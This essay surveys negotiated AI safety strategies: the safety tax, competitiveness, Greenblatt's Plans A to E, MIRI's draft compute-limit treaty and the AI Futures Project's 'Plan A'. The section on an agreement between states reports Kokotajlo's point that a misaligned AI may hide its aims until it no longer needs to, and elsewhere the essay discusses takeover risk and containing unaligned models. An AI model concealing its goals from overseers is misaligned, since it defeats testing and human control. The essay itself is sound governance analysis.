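# Negotiated AI safety strategies and the cost of safety to competitiveness

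## What a negotiated safety strategy is and why competition matters

A negotiated safety strategy is a plan for making AI safe that works only if rival developers or states also accept its burdens, whether by agreement or because someone compels them. Such plans are needed because a company that tests its systems for longer, restricts what they may do, or keeps a person in charge of decisions a machine could make faster may fall behind a competitor that does none of this. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether an agreement can solve that problem, and about what developers should do if it can't.

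OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, supplied a plain instance in late 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November, that the company's pause in September had come at a "real competitive cost", and that they did not know whether rivals held themselves to comparable standards. Hence their call for shared ones. The second admission matters as much as the first. Had every rival paid the same price, the pause would still have cost OpenAI time and money, but it need not have cost it any ground. (OpenAI would of course gain if its rivals slowed down, so its own account of what it gave up deserves some caution.)

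### Two kinds of competitiveness

Competitiveness here means how well a safe way of building AI keeps up with unsafe ways in cost, speed and capability. Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, found the concept unclear and split it in two. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead. A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system, if the method works, would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do.

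Imitative amplification, one of the eleven proposals, could fail either test. In this method, a person answers questions with a model's help, engineers train the model to imitate that assisted person, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. At intervals, the assisted person also inspects the model for signs of deception. Hubinger thought the training might be efficient enough for work that consists mostly of thinking. But if the models turn out too opaque to pass inspection, the project stalls and loses its lead. The finished system approximates a vast tree of people who consult one another. If some problems require sudden insight that no such tree can reproduce, the system may be safe and on schedule, but it cannot do the hardest work.

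The test of training competitiveness depends on how large a lead a developer has, so the same method can pass for one developer and fail for another. If a precaution adds four months to a project, a company eight months ahead of its nearest rival can still finish first, but a company only two months ahead can't.

Other writers divide competitiveness differently. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps the same pair but calls the first part implementation competitiveness. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, listed performance, cost and date. A system is date-competitive if developers can finish it sooner than its competitors or not much later. Treating delay separately is useful because its importance depends on the kind of contest. Kokotajlo imagined a world in which one project's AI improves so fast that whoever finishes first controls what follows. In that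 world, a rival system twice as capable and half as expensive still loses if it arrives 100 days late. He also imagined a world in which AI spreads through the economy over several decades, where a 100-day delay hardly matters but small differences in price and quality matter a great deal. He offered these as illustrations and did not claim that either was likely.

Hubinger also insisted that safety alone is not enough. A team that builds nothing causes no catastrophe, but it also does nothing to reduce the danger from everyone else's systems. His overview deliberately leaves out global coordination around not building advanced AI, so his criteria test whether a method can survive among rivals who don't use it. A method that fails these criteria might still work if every serious competitor had to use it.

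### The safety tax

The safety tax is what a developer loses in money, time or capability by taking a precaution. Older texts call it the alignment tax, where alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry by the pseudonymous markovial on an alignment research website, describes a scale from 0%, where the safe system gives up nothing, to 100%, where it cannot do the task at all and the only choice is between an unsafe system and no system. The entry places most real cases somewhere in between.

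The two ends call for different strategies. If the tax is close to 0%, researchers need only find the safe method, publish it and make it easy to use. Even a developer that cares only about profit has no reason to refuse it. If the tax is close to 100%, publishing a better method won't help, because the only safe option is not to build the system. One company can choose not to build it, but that does not stop a rival from building the unsafe version. Preventing that requires an agreement, or a power that can impose one.

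In between, much depends on the market. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued that even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch to a competitor. His example was OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E 2, which launched with conservative safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and were more widely adopted. As Leike conceded, the products also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot show that the safeguards caused the difference in adoption.

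The tax can also be negative. OpenAI made InstructGPT, a family of language models, by training its earlier model GPT-3 to follow instructions. Human judges preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Customers wanted the aligned model because it was trained to help them, so developers don't need a treaty to pursue this kind of alignment. But the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which Leike noted may carry their own tax when a model refuses legitimate requests.

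Percentages in this literature need some care, since authors do not all use the same scale. Leike measured the performance tax by the extra computing power that the safer system needs to match the other's results. If engineers must always generate two answers and keep the better one, they use twice the computing power, and he called that a tax of 100%. On the scale that runs from no loss to total loss, the same burden is far from the maximum. If output rises in proportion to computing power, a tax of T on Leike's measure means that a fixed budget yields 1/(1 + T) as much work, and the share lost is

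L = T / (1 + T).

If output is proportional to computing power, a Leike tax of 100% means losing half the output, and a Leike tax of 1,000% means losing about 91%. The loss reaches 100% only when no amount of extra computing would close the gap. The conversion is rough because output is seldom exactly proportional to computing power, but it prevents readers from mistaking a 100% tax for a total loss.

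A safety tax can be high on one task and still add little to the total cost. The Effective Altruism Forum post *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* considers a safeguard that makes an action 100 times as expensive. Applying it to every action would ruin any developer, but applying it only to the one action in a thousand that could end in catastrophe adds about 10% to the total. This requires someone to be able to identify those actions in advance. Leike made a similar calculation for AI systems that do safety research. If the research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without any tax, a tax of 1,000% raises it to 11%. A developer might well accept that, because such systems do not have to compete for customers.

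### Paying alone and paying together

markovial credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two ways of dealing with the tax. Companies and governments can find the will to accept it, or researchers can reduce it until developers accept it without much persuasion. Reducing the tax makes room for unilateral strategies, which one developer or state can carry out whatever its rivals do. Finding the will to accept it usually leads to negotiated strategies, although a developer with a long lead can accept a moderate tax alone.

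Developers are less willing to give up competitiveness for safety when they suspect that others won't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes a collective-action problem in which each developer may value safety but still reasonably decide to test less or release sooner because of what it expects the others to do. Together, those decisions can produce a more dangerous world than the developers would have preferred. Formal models give similar results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces one strand of them to Armstrong and colleagues, who showed in 2016 how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to take care. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the opinions of 272 experts, one anonymous participant predicted that market forces would push firms to release models even when they understood internally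 that outsized harm was probable, though a single comment is weak evidence of how firms behave.

Competition can sometimes increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to other businesses. Those businesses bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the provider recovers some of its safety spending. Stronger competition among these customers, whom the analysis treats as alike, generally raises that spending. The result does not cover a race between two frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. Customers in the analysis also have no obvious reason to pay for protection against harms that fall mainly on other people.

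An agreement to share the tax would remove only part of the burden. Leike pointed out that even a company without competitors has reasons to avoid an expensive safety method: a weaker model is worth less to customers, the development money could go elsewhere, and every day of delay means lost sales. An agreement can remove the disadvantage of paying the tax when others do not, but bearing the remaining cost takes political will, the readiness of governments and company leaders to accept costs to reduce the risks of AI. An agreement also creates a new temptation to defect, or break it openly or in secret, because a company may gain a great deal by doing so while everyone else slows down. The parties therefore need verification, a way to check that the others are keeping their word.

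### Three levels of agreement

Companies could make an agreement among themselves. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman talked with OpenAI's staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers, and adds that consensus might be hard to reach. The same month Altman endorsed pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, in the Free Press Journal, quotes him as saying that companies could start to earn public confidence without waiting for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law, which limits deals between competitors. A voluntary pact can begin quickly, but it binds only the companies that join, and they can leave.

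National law also binds companies that would never sign a pact. In an essay of 30 November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for federal legislation in the United States. He argued that voluntary measures are insufficient and that only law can secure compliance across the industry, as UA.News reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such a law would set the same minimum requirements for every company it covers, but competitors abroad could carry on as before unless their own governments acted.

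The same problem arises between states. In September 2026 President Trump rejected calls for an American slowdown, saying the United States must keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI, wins", Business Today reported in *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. On that view, a safety tax that falls equally on all American companies still puts the United States at a disadvantage, because it doesn't apply to Chinese companies. An agreement between states would have to cover companies in both countries. In June 2026 Altman and OpenAI's chief researcher, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects and slow frontier development when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Altman later named international coordination as the clearest case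 in which OpenAI would need a government's help, The Free Press Journal reported.

### The disputed argument

The argument against negotiated safety strategies is that they will fail because they depend on agreements that governments and companies will not reach and keep. These strategies would make the developers who adopt them slower than rivals who skip the precautions, or make their systems more expensive or less capable, so they work only if the rivals accept the same disadvantages.

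There are four views on negotiated safety strategies. Some people want to make an agreement unnecessary by developing safety methods that one developer could adopt alone without losing much competitiveness. Supporters of an agreement between states think some dangers can't be adequately addressed without one, however difficult the politics. A third group wants the leading developers to slow down together under law, and hopes their existing lead will let them do so without falling behind. Opponents of negotiated restraint think attempts at it will fail, or will do harm by holding back the developers who comply while others go ahead.

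## The case for safety methods that need no agreement

In February 2017 Paul Christiano argued that a safe way of building AI should be secure, scalable and competitive. A secure method works even in the worst circumstances, and its inventors can give an argument for why it works. A scalable method keeps working as its underlying learning algorithms grow more powerful. A competitive method produces AI as efficient and capable as the best that anyone could build by any means.

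Christiano remarked that avoiding unsafe AI is easy, because a developer can always build a spreadsheet instead. It is harder to determine how much the developer gives up by choosing the safe option. Ideally, the safe system would need no extra engineering for each new field, little extra data or computing power, and no ban on useful techniques.

His exact test was looser than that ideal. He would count a method as a success if the extra resources it needed grew sublinearly, meaning that the share of resources going to safety falls towards zero as systems become more powerful. Suppose, for illustration, that a project with R units of resources must use √R of them for safety. A project with 100 units would use 10, or 10%, while a project with 10,000 units would use 100, or 1%. A method that takes 10% at every scale fails the test, even though many developers could spare that much. A method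 that takes a very large share today can still pass if its share falls towards zero later, but that is little help to a developer who may lose its lead before then.

Scalability matters because it keeps the safety tax down. If a safety method breaks each time machine learning improves, developers must keep paying for research to repair it, and they must choose between safety and capability again with every generation of models.

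### Why Christiano insisted on competitiveness

One of Christiano's reasons was a worry about wishful thinking. If a proposal forbids developers to use some technique, it will clearly put them at a disadvantage, but nobody can say how large, because that depends on how useful the technique turns out to be. Researchers can then easily persuade themselves that the disadvantage will probably be bearable. Demanding near-parity from the start gives them less room to do this. Christiano also thought that a method compatible with every foreseeable technique is more likely to work with unforeseen ones.

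His other reason was political. A developer cannot on its own adopt an uncompetitive method, because without coordination, whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe will build the most efficient systems. Refusing to build superhuman systems would be no more stable, since it would last only while everyone with access to AI held back. Governments could require safety spending or restrict deployment, but Christiano thought such rules would be hard to enforce within one country and harder between countries, because a government that handicaps its own industry risks losing ground to a less prudent one.

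He expected society to accept some loss of efficiency in exchange for reliable alignment, but argued that the coordination problem gets harder as that loss grows, so researchers should make it as easy as they can. He did not conclude that a method is worthless or must fail because it is noticeably less efficient.

Christiano admitted that his requirements might be impossible to meet. If so, he wanted researchers to find out exactly why, partly so that people could build institutions to handle what alignment methods could not. One reader doubted that researchers would find out. They might spend years looking for a method they could show to be robust without either finding one or learning that none was possible. Meanwhile, the systems developers built might turn out to be robust enough. The reader was thinking mainly of security, but the same could happen to people who insist on a method that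 barely reduces competitiveness.

### Whether a safe superintelligence could keep up

In *Buck's Shortform*, a collection of his posts, Buck Shlegeris doubted that any method yet proposed could meet the standard for superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than people. Even if engineers overcame every practical difficulty, he would not be confident that they could build aligned superintelligent systems "competitive with unaligned ones". He thought they would need to be lucky about facts that nobody can check without training a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

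Shlegeris gave two examples. The first was amplification, the family of methods that includes Hubinger's imitative amplification. An amplified system is supposed to reach its decisions without searching through ways of thinking that people cannot interpret. An unaligned system has no such restriction, so the amplified system can compete only if it can do everything the unaligned one does by more intelligible means. Shlegeris thought it probably could not. The second was transparency research, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. At best, it can provide the clearest explanation a human could follow. Some concepts may be too complicated or alien for any such explanation, and a developer who insists on one anyway will have to settle for a much weaker system.

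A commenter on the post asked what Shlegeris meant by "competitive". The commenter had given up hope of a 0% tax, partly because a system that waits for human approval will always be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. They asked whether Shlegeris thought even a 1% tax made a strategy insufficient, or whether he feared that safe methods would reach a limit beyond which the tax jumps to 100%. If he meant the limit, the commenter suggested, "sufficiently capable" would describe the requirement better than "competitive".

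A simple calculation shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose that rivals advance at a steady pace and that a precaution slows the leader by a fraction t. The gap then closes by t months each month, so a lead of L months lasts for

L / t months.

A developer with a three-month lead that accepts a 1% slowdown stays ahead for 300 months, or 25 years. With a 30% slowdown, it stays ahead for ten months. If it hits a wall, it stops altogether, which is a 100% slowdown, and its rivals catch up after three months. The calculation fails once AI systems do much of the research, because each developer's pace then depends on how capable its systems already are. Still, it is hard to see why a 1% slowdown would make a developer uncompetitive.

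Another way to relax Christiano's standard is to require less of the safe system. Shlegeris himself thought limited methods worth developing, in part because people might only need to align slightly superhuman systems, which could then take over the alignment research. One reader of a longer essay on the same problem argued that an aligned AI need not match its unaligned rivals if it is much better than people at alignment research. Another answered that it might then be racing an unaligned AI that works on capabilities, which is probably easier because progress is easier to measure. The first replied that the plan works if the aligned system arrives early enough. So even the relaxed standard requires a lead, though perhaps a shorter one.

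The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, relaxed the standard differently. His definition of a solution does not require "fully competitive safety", his term for the ability to keep pace with extremely incautious actors. He also wanted people to consider giving up some of the benefits of superintelligence for safety, or getting those benefits without building superintelligent agents. This makes the technical problem easier, but someone still has to deal with the incautious actors.

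### The argument in six steps

The case against relying on costly methods can be set out like this:

1. The safe method costs its user ground, in time, money or capability.
2. At least one serious rival will decline to pay that cost.
3. That rival will overtake the careful developer, unless the careful developer gives in and drops the method.
4. Only an agreement can prevent this.
5. Such an agreement is unrealistic.
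6. Therefore the strategy fails.

The argument is strong because a careful developer needs every serious rival to cooperate, while a reckless one can act without anyone's permission. A safety method that kept developers competitive would remove the need for that cooperation, and developers would still have the method if negotiations collapsed.

Any method with a positive tax satisfies the first premise, but the argument holds only if the method also sets its users back enough to matter before rivals arrive.

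The second premise becomes more plausible as the number of developers grows. Suppose six developers each have a 90% chance of accepting a loss of competitiveness for safety, and decide independently. The chance that all six accept is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so even in a group of mostly responsible companies, at least one would refuse nearly half the time. But real developers' decisions aren't independent, because they watch one another and a serious accident might frighten all of them at once. A refusal also matters only if the developer who refuses is close enough to the front. And as Christiano's concession implies, the chance of a refusal depends on how much competitiveness developers would lose.

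What happens after a refusal depends partly on the lead and on how much harm a single reckless project can do. Another reader of the longer essay asked whether deploying one unsafe system could be enough for disaster, and found the idea surprising if AI improves gradually. With gradual progress, several careful developers might have capable systems in use by the time a reckless rival caught up, and those systems could help defend everyone else. But if one project can get far ahead within weeks and control what follows, as in the first of Kokotajlo's two imagined worlds, the third premise is as bad as it sounds.

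The fourth premise leaves out at least two possibilities. Researchers might reduce the tax before the race becomes close, as Christiano hoped to do, or a single state might build a long enough lead for its project to absorb the tax. National law is only a limited exception, since it does not bind foreign rivals. So the premise holds only when the tax stays high and nobody has a long enough lead to absorb it.

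That leaves the claim that an agreement is unrealistic.

### Unlikely, impossible, or not worth working for

"Unrealistic" can mean that an agreement is unlikely, impossible, or not worth working for. People easily confuse these meanings, but the conclusion that safety methods must work without an agreement follows only if one is impossible. If an agreement is merely unlikely, a strategy that needs one has a low chance of success, which still has to be compared with the chances of other strategies. Whether an agreement is worth working for also depends on how much difference the work would make.

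An invented example shows how the comparison goes. Suppose that a competitive safety method has a 20% chance of preventing catastrophe and needs no agreement. A costlier method has a 70% chance, but only under an agreement, and is useless without one. If p is the probability of an agreement, the costlier method succeeds with probability 0.7p. It is the better bet when

0.7p > 0.2, or p > 0.2/0.7 ≈ 29%.

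The strategy that depends on an agreement can therefore be the better choice even when an agreement is unlikely, say 35%. If the chance of an agreement is only 10%, that strategy is clearly worse, with a 7% chance of success against 20% for the alternative.

Here p must be the chance that an agreement comes in time, covers the rivals that matter and lasts long enough. If those conditions have chances of 60%, 80% and 60%, each given the ones before it, p is just under 29%. That is almost exactly the break-even point, even though each condition is more likely than not to be met.

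The break-even point also moves with the assumptions. Christiano's side could object that an agreement would help the competitive method too, by giving researchers more time to get it right. If an agreement raises that method's chance from 20% to 40%, the costlier method is better only when p exceeds 40%. Supporters of negotiation could object that nobody has to choose once and for all. If developers can try for an agreement and fall back on the competitive method when talks fail, the overall chance of success is

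0.7p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.5p,

which beats 20% for any p above zero. The fallback would probably suffer from the time and talent spent on negotiation. But even if its chance fell by half, to 10%, trying for an agreement would pay off once p exceeded about 17%.

With the same numbers, even an unlikely agreement can be worth working for. Assume the fallback is fully intact and an agreement has a 10% chance. A group could spend a year raising that chance to 15%, or spend it improving the competitive method's odds from 20% to 22%. The political work adds 2.5 percentage points to the overall chance of success, and the technical work adds 1.8. With some other numbers, the technical work would add more. An agreement that is 60% likely could also be not worth working for, if no one's work would make it more likely.

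The 20% chance given to the competitive method deserves as much suspicion as the chance of a political agreement. In the longer essay on whether aligned systems can match unaligned ones, the author put the chance at about 30% that, before AI reaches general human ability, researchers will find a scheme that looks really good and clearly solves most of the problems with current ones. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, put it at perhaps 20% on a stricter reading that ruled out relying on lucky facts about how AI systems generalise. These are personal guesses from several years ago, and they are not estimates of survival, since Shah thought it plausible that systems without such a guarantee would behave well in every situation they met. But they are low enough that dismissing treaties as wishful looks one-sided, because someone who calls a 25% chance of an agreement unrealistic ought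 to say the same about a 25% chance of the technical breakthrough that would make it unnecessary.

### How much time each level of political will buys

The six steps treat an agreement as something that either exists or doesn't. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, replaced that choice with a scale. He described five situations in order of political will, each with a plan to suit it. (His Plan A is not the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, a separate work by the AI Futures Project.)

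| Plan | Where the political will comes from | Time available for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little support from the rest | Almost none |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

On this scale, whether a method is competitive depends on how much time the developer has. A precaution that delays a project by six months fits easily into Plans A and B. It fits into Plan C only if the company's lead is towards the upper end of the range, and it doesn't fit into Plan D. A precaution that takes two years needs Plan A or a fairly generous version of Plan B.

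Little of the scale in the table depends on a treaty. Plan C needs no rival's consent, because the leading company uses up its own lead. In Plan B, one government secures the time, so the plan may bind American companies but does not require China's agreement. Someone who is certain that international cooperation will fail therefore has a reason to give up on Plan A, but not to dismiss every precaution that reduces competitiveness.

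Greenblatt's estimates suggest that extra time is valuable. He put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, but the gap is large enough that even a modest chance of moving to a safer plan would be worth a lot. Yet he concluded that people should focus mainly on advancing Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. This is consistent with his estimates, because the safest situation may be so unlikely, or so hard to bring about, that effort does more good on Plans C and D.

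A lead over rivals provides time for safety work only if the leader uses it for that. A company nine months ahead can use those months to test its systems or to extend its lead to twelve. Plan C avoids negotiation with rivals but still requires political will from people inside the company, who may have to explain to investors why the next model is late.

How much time people need depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. One analysis compares three broad strategies across levels of difficulty and timelines, defined as the number of years until AI can fully replace a remote worker. Under Cooperative Development, national and international rules keep trustworthy developers ahead, and they spread protective technology through society. Under Strategic Advantage, the United States or a group of allies races to build aligned AI first, usually by taking control of private projects.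 A Global Moratorium slows or stops frontier development above some level of capability.

Cooperative Development works best when alignment is fairly easy or there is plenty of time. With more than 20 years to go, it remains attractive even if alignment is hard, because researchers have time to learn. Strategic Advantage becomes more attractive when timelines are under five years and alignment is easy or moderately hard, because developers can then succeed quickly but cooperation may come too late. If alignment is very hard and time is short or moderate, only the moratorium is viable, because nobody could control the AI regardless of who built it first.

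This comparison deliberately leaves out political odds, assuming that all three strategies are feasible in principle and that the reader has no prior preference among them. Cooperative Development is the easiest to bring about because it extends what governments already do, Strategic Advantage comes next, and the moratorium is the least likely. So the harder alignment is, the more people need a moratorium, the strategy they are least likely to get. In the invented example, hard alignment reduces the competitive method's 20% and may leave the chance of an agreement unchanged, which lowers the break-even point. Someone who believes both that alignment is very hard and that agreements are hopeless has no good option on this list, because poor odds for a treaty don't improve the odds of the technical alternative.

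### Plans that don't depend on a chain of conditions

Negotiated strategies are easy to criticize because they so visibly depend on governments agreeing. Technical plans can depend on just as many things going right. One critic examined Google's April 2025 safety plan, which he considered the best from any frontier developer, and counted eight conditions that could each make the whole plan fail if false. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be 0.9⁸, or about 43%. At 80% each, it would be about 17%.

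The critic recommended a broad plan, with several measures that rest on different assumptions, so that one can work where another fails. Three measures that each have a 40% chance of being enough, and that fail independently, give a 78% chance that at least one works. Google's plan has some breadth. It relies on an early AI system to help make later ones safe, and that step can succeed if developers align the early system, if they can easily spot its misalignment, or if the job doesn't require it to be aligned.

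Safety measures may not fail independently. If alignment proves much harder than expected, several technical measures may fail together, and if governments lose interest in AI risk, several political ones may. The critic acknowledged that the number of conditions a plan depends on matters less than the probability that they all hold at once. A plan with one very unlikely condition can be worse than a plan with eight likely ones, so depending on fewer conditions does not automatically give methods that need no agreement an advantage. The plan he thought broadest came from Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who considered four possible futures and preferred one in which governments build the means to halt AI development and then use them. He read that strategy as depending on the fewest conditions of the four.

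*A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* takes a similar approach without a master plan. It proposes work in four areas: alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful and careful AI projects, and information security. Work in any of these areas can improve the odds without waiting for the others. The list includes both unilateral and negotiated strategies. A company can protect its models from theft whatever its rivals do, but standards achieve much more if rivals adopt them too.

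Some combinations work against each other, though. Careful AI projects are the controversial item in the playbook because many people concerned about AI risk suspect they do more harm than good. States face a similar problem, according to the comparison of governance strategies. A government that begins with cooperation can later switch to racing or to a moratorium, but one that begins with a race will find it hard to go back because its rivals will have started racing too. A country that pursues Strategic Advantage as insurance against failed negotiations may therefore make failure more likely.

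Research that lowers the safety tax, the competitiveness a developer loses by making its systems safe, is useful with or without an agreement. A developer can use the improved methods even if others don't. If an agreement is reached, each party gives up less by complying and has less to gain by cheating.

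## The case for an agreement between states

People who want states to agree on a slowdown doubt that research will lower the safety tax far enough before somebody builds superintelligence. Kokotajlo, who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, gave his reasons in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). A misaligned system that understands its situation may hide its aims until it no longer needs to, so developers can't count on tests to reveal the worst failures. They will probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart a training run with a different design. Safety measures also take time, so Kokotajlo thought it probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed. He said human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade, though a vast number of aligned AI researchers might finish in a few years.

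The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the danger of human extinction from AI, is less hopeful about using AI to help with alignment research. MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argued in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the first AI systems able to do this research may not be good enough at it, while better ones would be more dangerous to use. Developers would also need those systems to be aligned already, or would need a way to get useful work out of misaligned ones, and the researchers thought neither likely. If they are right, nobody can yet build a safe superintelligence, so the safety tax is 100%.

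A careful state acting alone can't do much about a tax that high. Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Getting from today's frontier to superintelligence might take longer, but both catch-up times are far shorter than the decades they think a halt may have to last.

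### A treaty to halt development

MIRI published its draft treaty in November 2025 and later revised it. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council, and as many other countries as possible would join. The central rule limits how much computing a developer may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs.

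| Total computing used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is below the training compute of some models already in use when MIRI wrote the draft. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

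Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 H100s provide. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A rough calculation shows how this cap supports the limits on training. Suppose each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its rated speed at the precision commonly used for training. Sixteen chips then perform 8 × 10¹⁵ a second and reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks. To reach 10²⁴ they need

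10²⁴ / (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years.

Less precise arithmetic might halve those times. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of the permitted size could therefore break the lower limit easily, but would need years to break the upper one.

Better algorithms would gradually make both limits ineffective. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP five years from now would achieve what takes 243 times as much computing today (3⁵). A single discovery can also suddenly reduce the computing needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

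For this reason the treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. The MIRI researchers admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they hope to keep the ban narrow, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars. They think the ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. If a country openly defied the treaty, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the country's AI projects by other means.

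Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for the treaty, so they propose introducing it in stages. Governments would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, then accept heavier obligations as their concern grew. But they also want the halt to begin before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, because once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. The longer the early stages last, the more likely the full treaty is to take effect too late.

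The halt would have no fixed end. The authors suggest conditions for lifting it that include a track record of several years in solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

They acknowledge that under an agreement the world would forgo useful AI, companies and financial markets would suffer, and inspections might expose secrets. They also acknowledge that governments could misuse their new surveillance powers, but think the present course is worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. The United States would also give up the lead that President Trump insists on keeping.

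### A pace that both states control

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, would let AI development continue at a speed that the United States and China set together. (From here on, "Plan A" means this scenario, which Greenblatt wrote with five others, and not the plan on his scale.) Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* called Plan A an arms control deal at the most basic level, "an old and simple idea" with many of the details worked out.

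The authors present Plan A as a recommendation, written in the form of a story. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explained the rules of the story in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The US government makes only good choices, while other countries behave believably, which includes trying to cheat. It goes like this:

1. In the late 2020s, after a series of alarming incidents, the American president proposes joint regulation and China agrees.
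2. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips. Few companies design these chips and few factories make them, so governments can order them to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check.
3. They trace existing chips, expecting to find nearly all of them, and move them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop.
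4. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models up to a ceiling. Both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and at the same rate.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and they put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment.
6. Around 2040, once they are very confident that the systems are aligned, they give AI the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons and then allow superintelligence. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030.

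During the pause, safety depends mainly on containing the models, because nobody can yet be sure that they are aligned.

The shared ceiling directly addresses the problem of competitiveness. If American and Chinese companies must all stop at the same level, none of them gains by skipping a precaution to go beyond it. Each country still regulates its own companies, and other countries join in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth. Rodriguez and Cox describe this wealth as very large, with the economy roughly doubling every year. In their account, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s, so the government pays every citizen a dividend.

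Kokotajlo also wanted the deal to be reversible. If it broke down after years of building data centres, the race would resume with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power. Plan A therefore gives each state the means to destroy the other's new data centres. The US puts its centres in Mongolia, where China can reach them, and China puts its centres in Canada, where the US can reach them. The chips also stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted permission from the other side. Plan A calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

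### The danger of going too slowly

Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) introduced as a proposal to slow everything down, also warns against going too slowly. The biggest concern is that the deal will collapse before anyone has made good use of it, as several arms treaties have. Another is that a state might hide a few chips and, after ten years or more, use them to build something dangerous. As chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and inspectors could not find every such machine. In a point that the main text leaves out, Alexander added that a long delay allows more time for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters that AI might have helped prevent.

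An invented figure illustrates the first of these fears. If a deal has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. That is a good reason to start using the time early. It isn't yet a reason to prefer Plan A to a halt, because a halt that collapses after 15 years has still provided 15 years. The comparison also depends on how dangerous the world is right after the collapse.

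A halt may have the advantage here. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that governments destroy many of the existing chips, the advanced factories, and the machines needed to build more. If the deal then failed, the commenter expected rebuilding to take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive the deal. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it could make hidden chips more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips gains little when everyone else has advanced AI, but it might get far ahead in a world that has given up computing. The commenter doubted that a secret project could last, since chips tend to fail after about five years and other countries would notice an army of robots.

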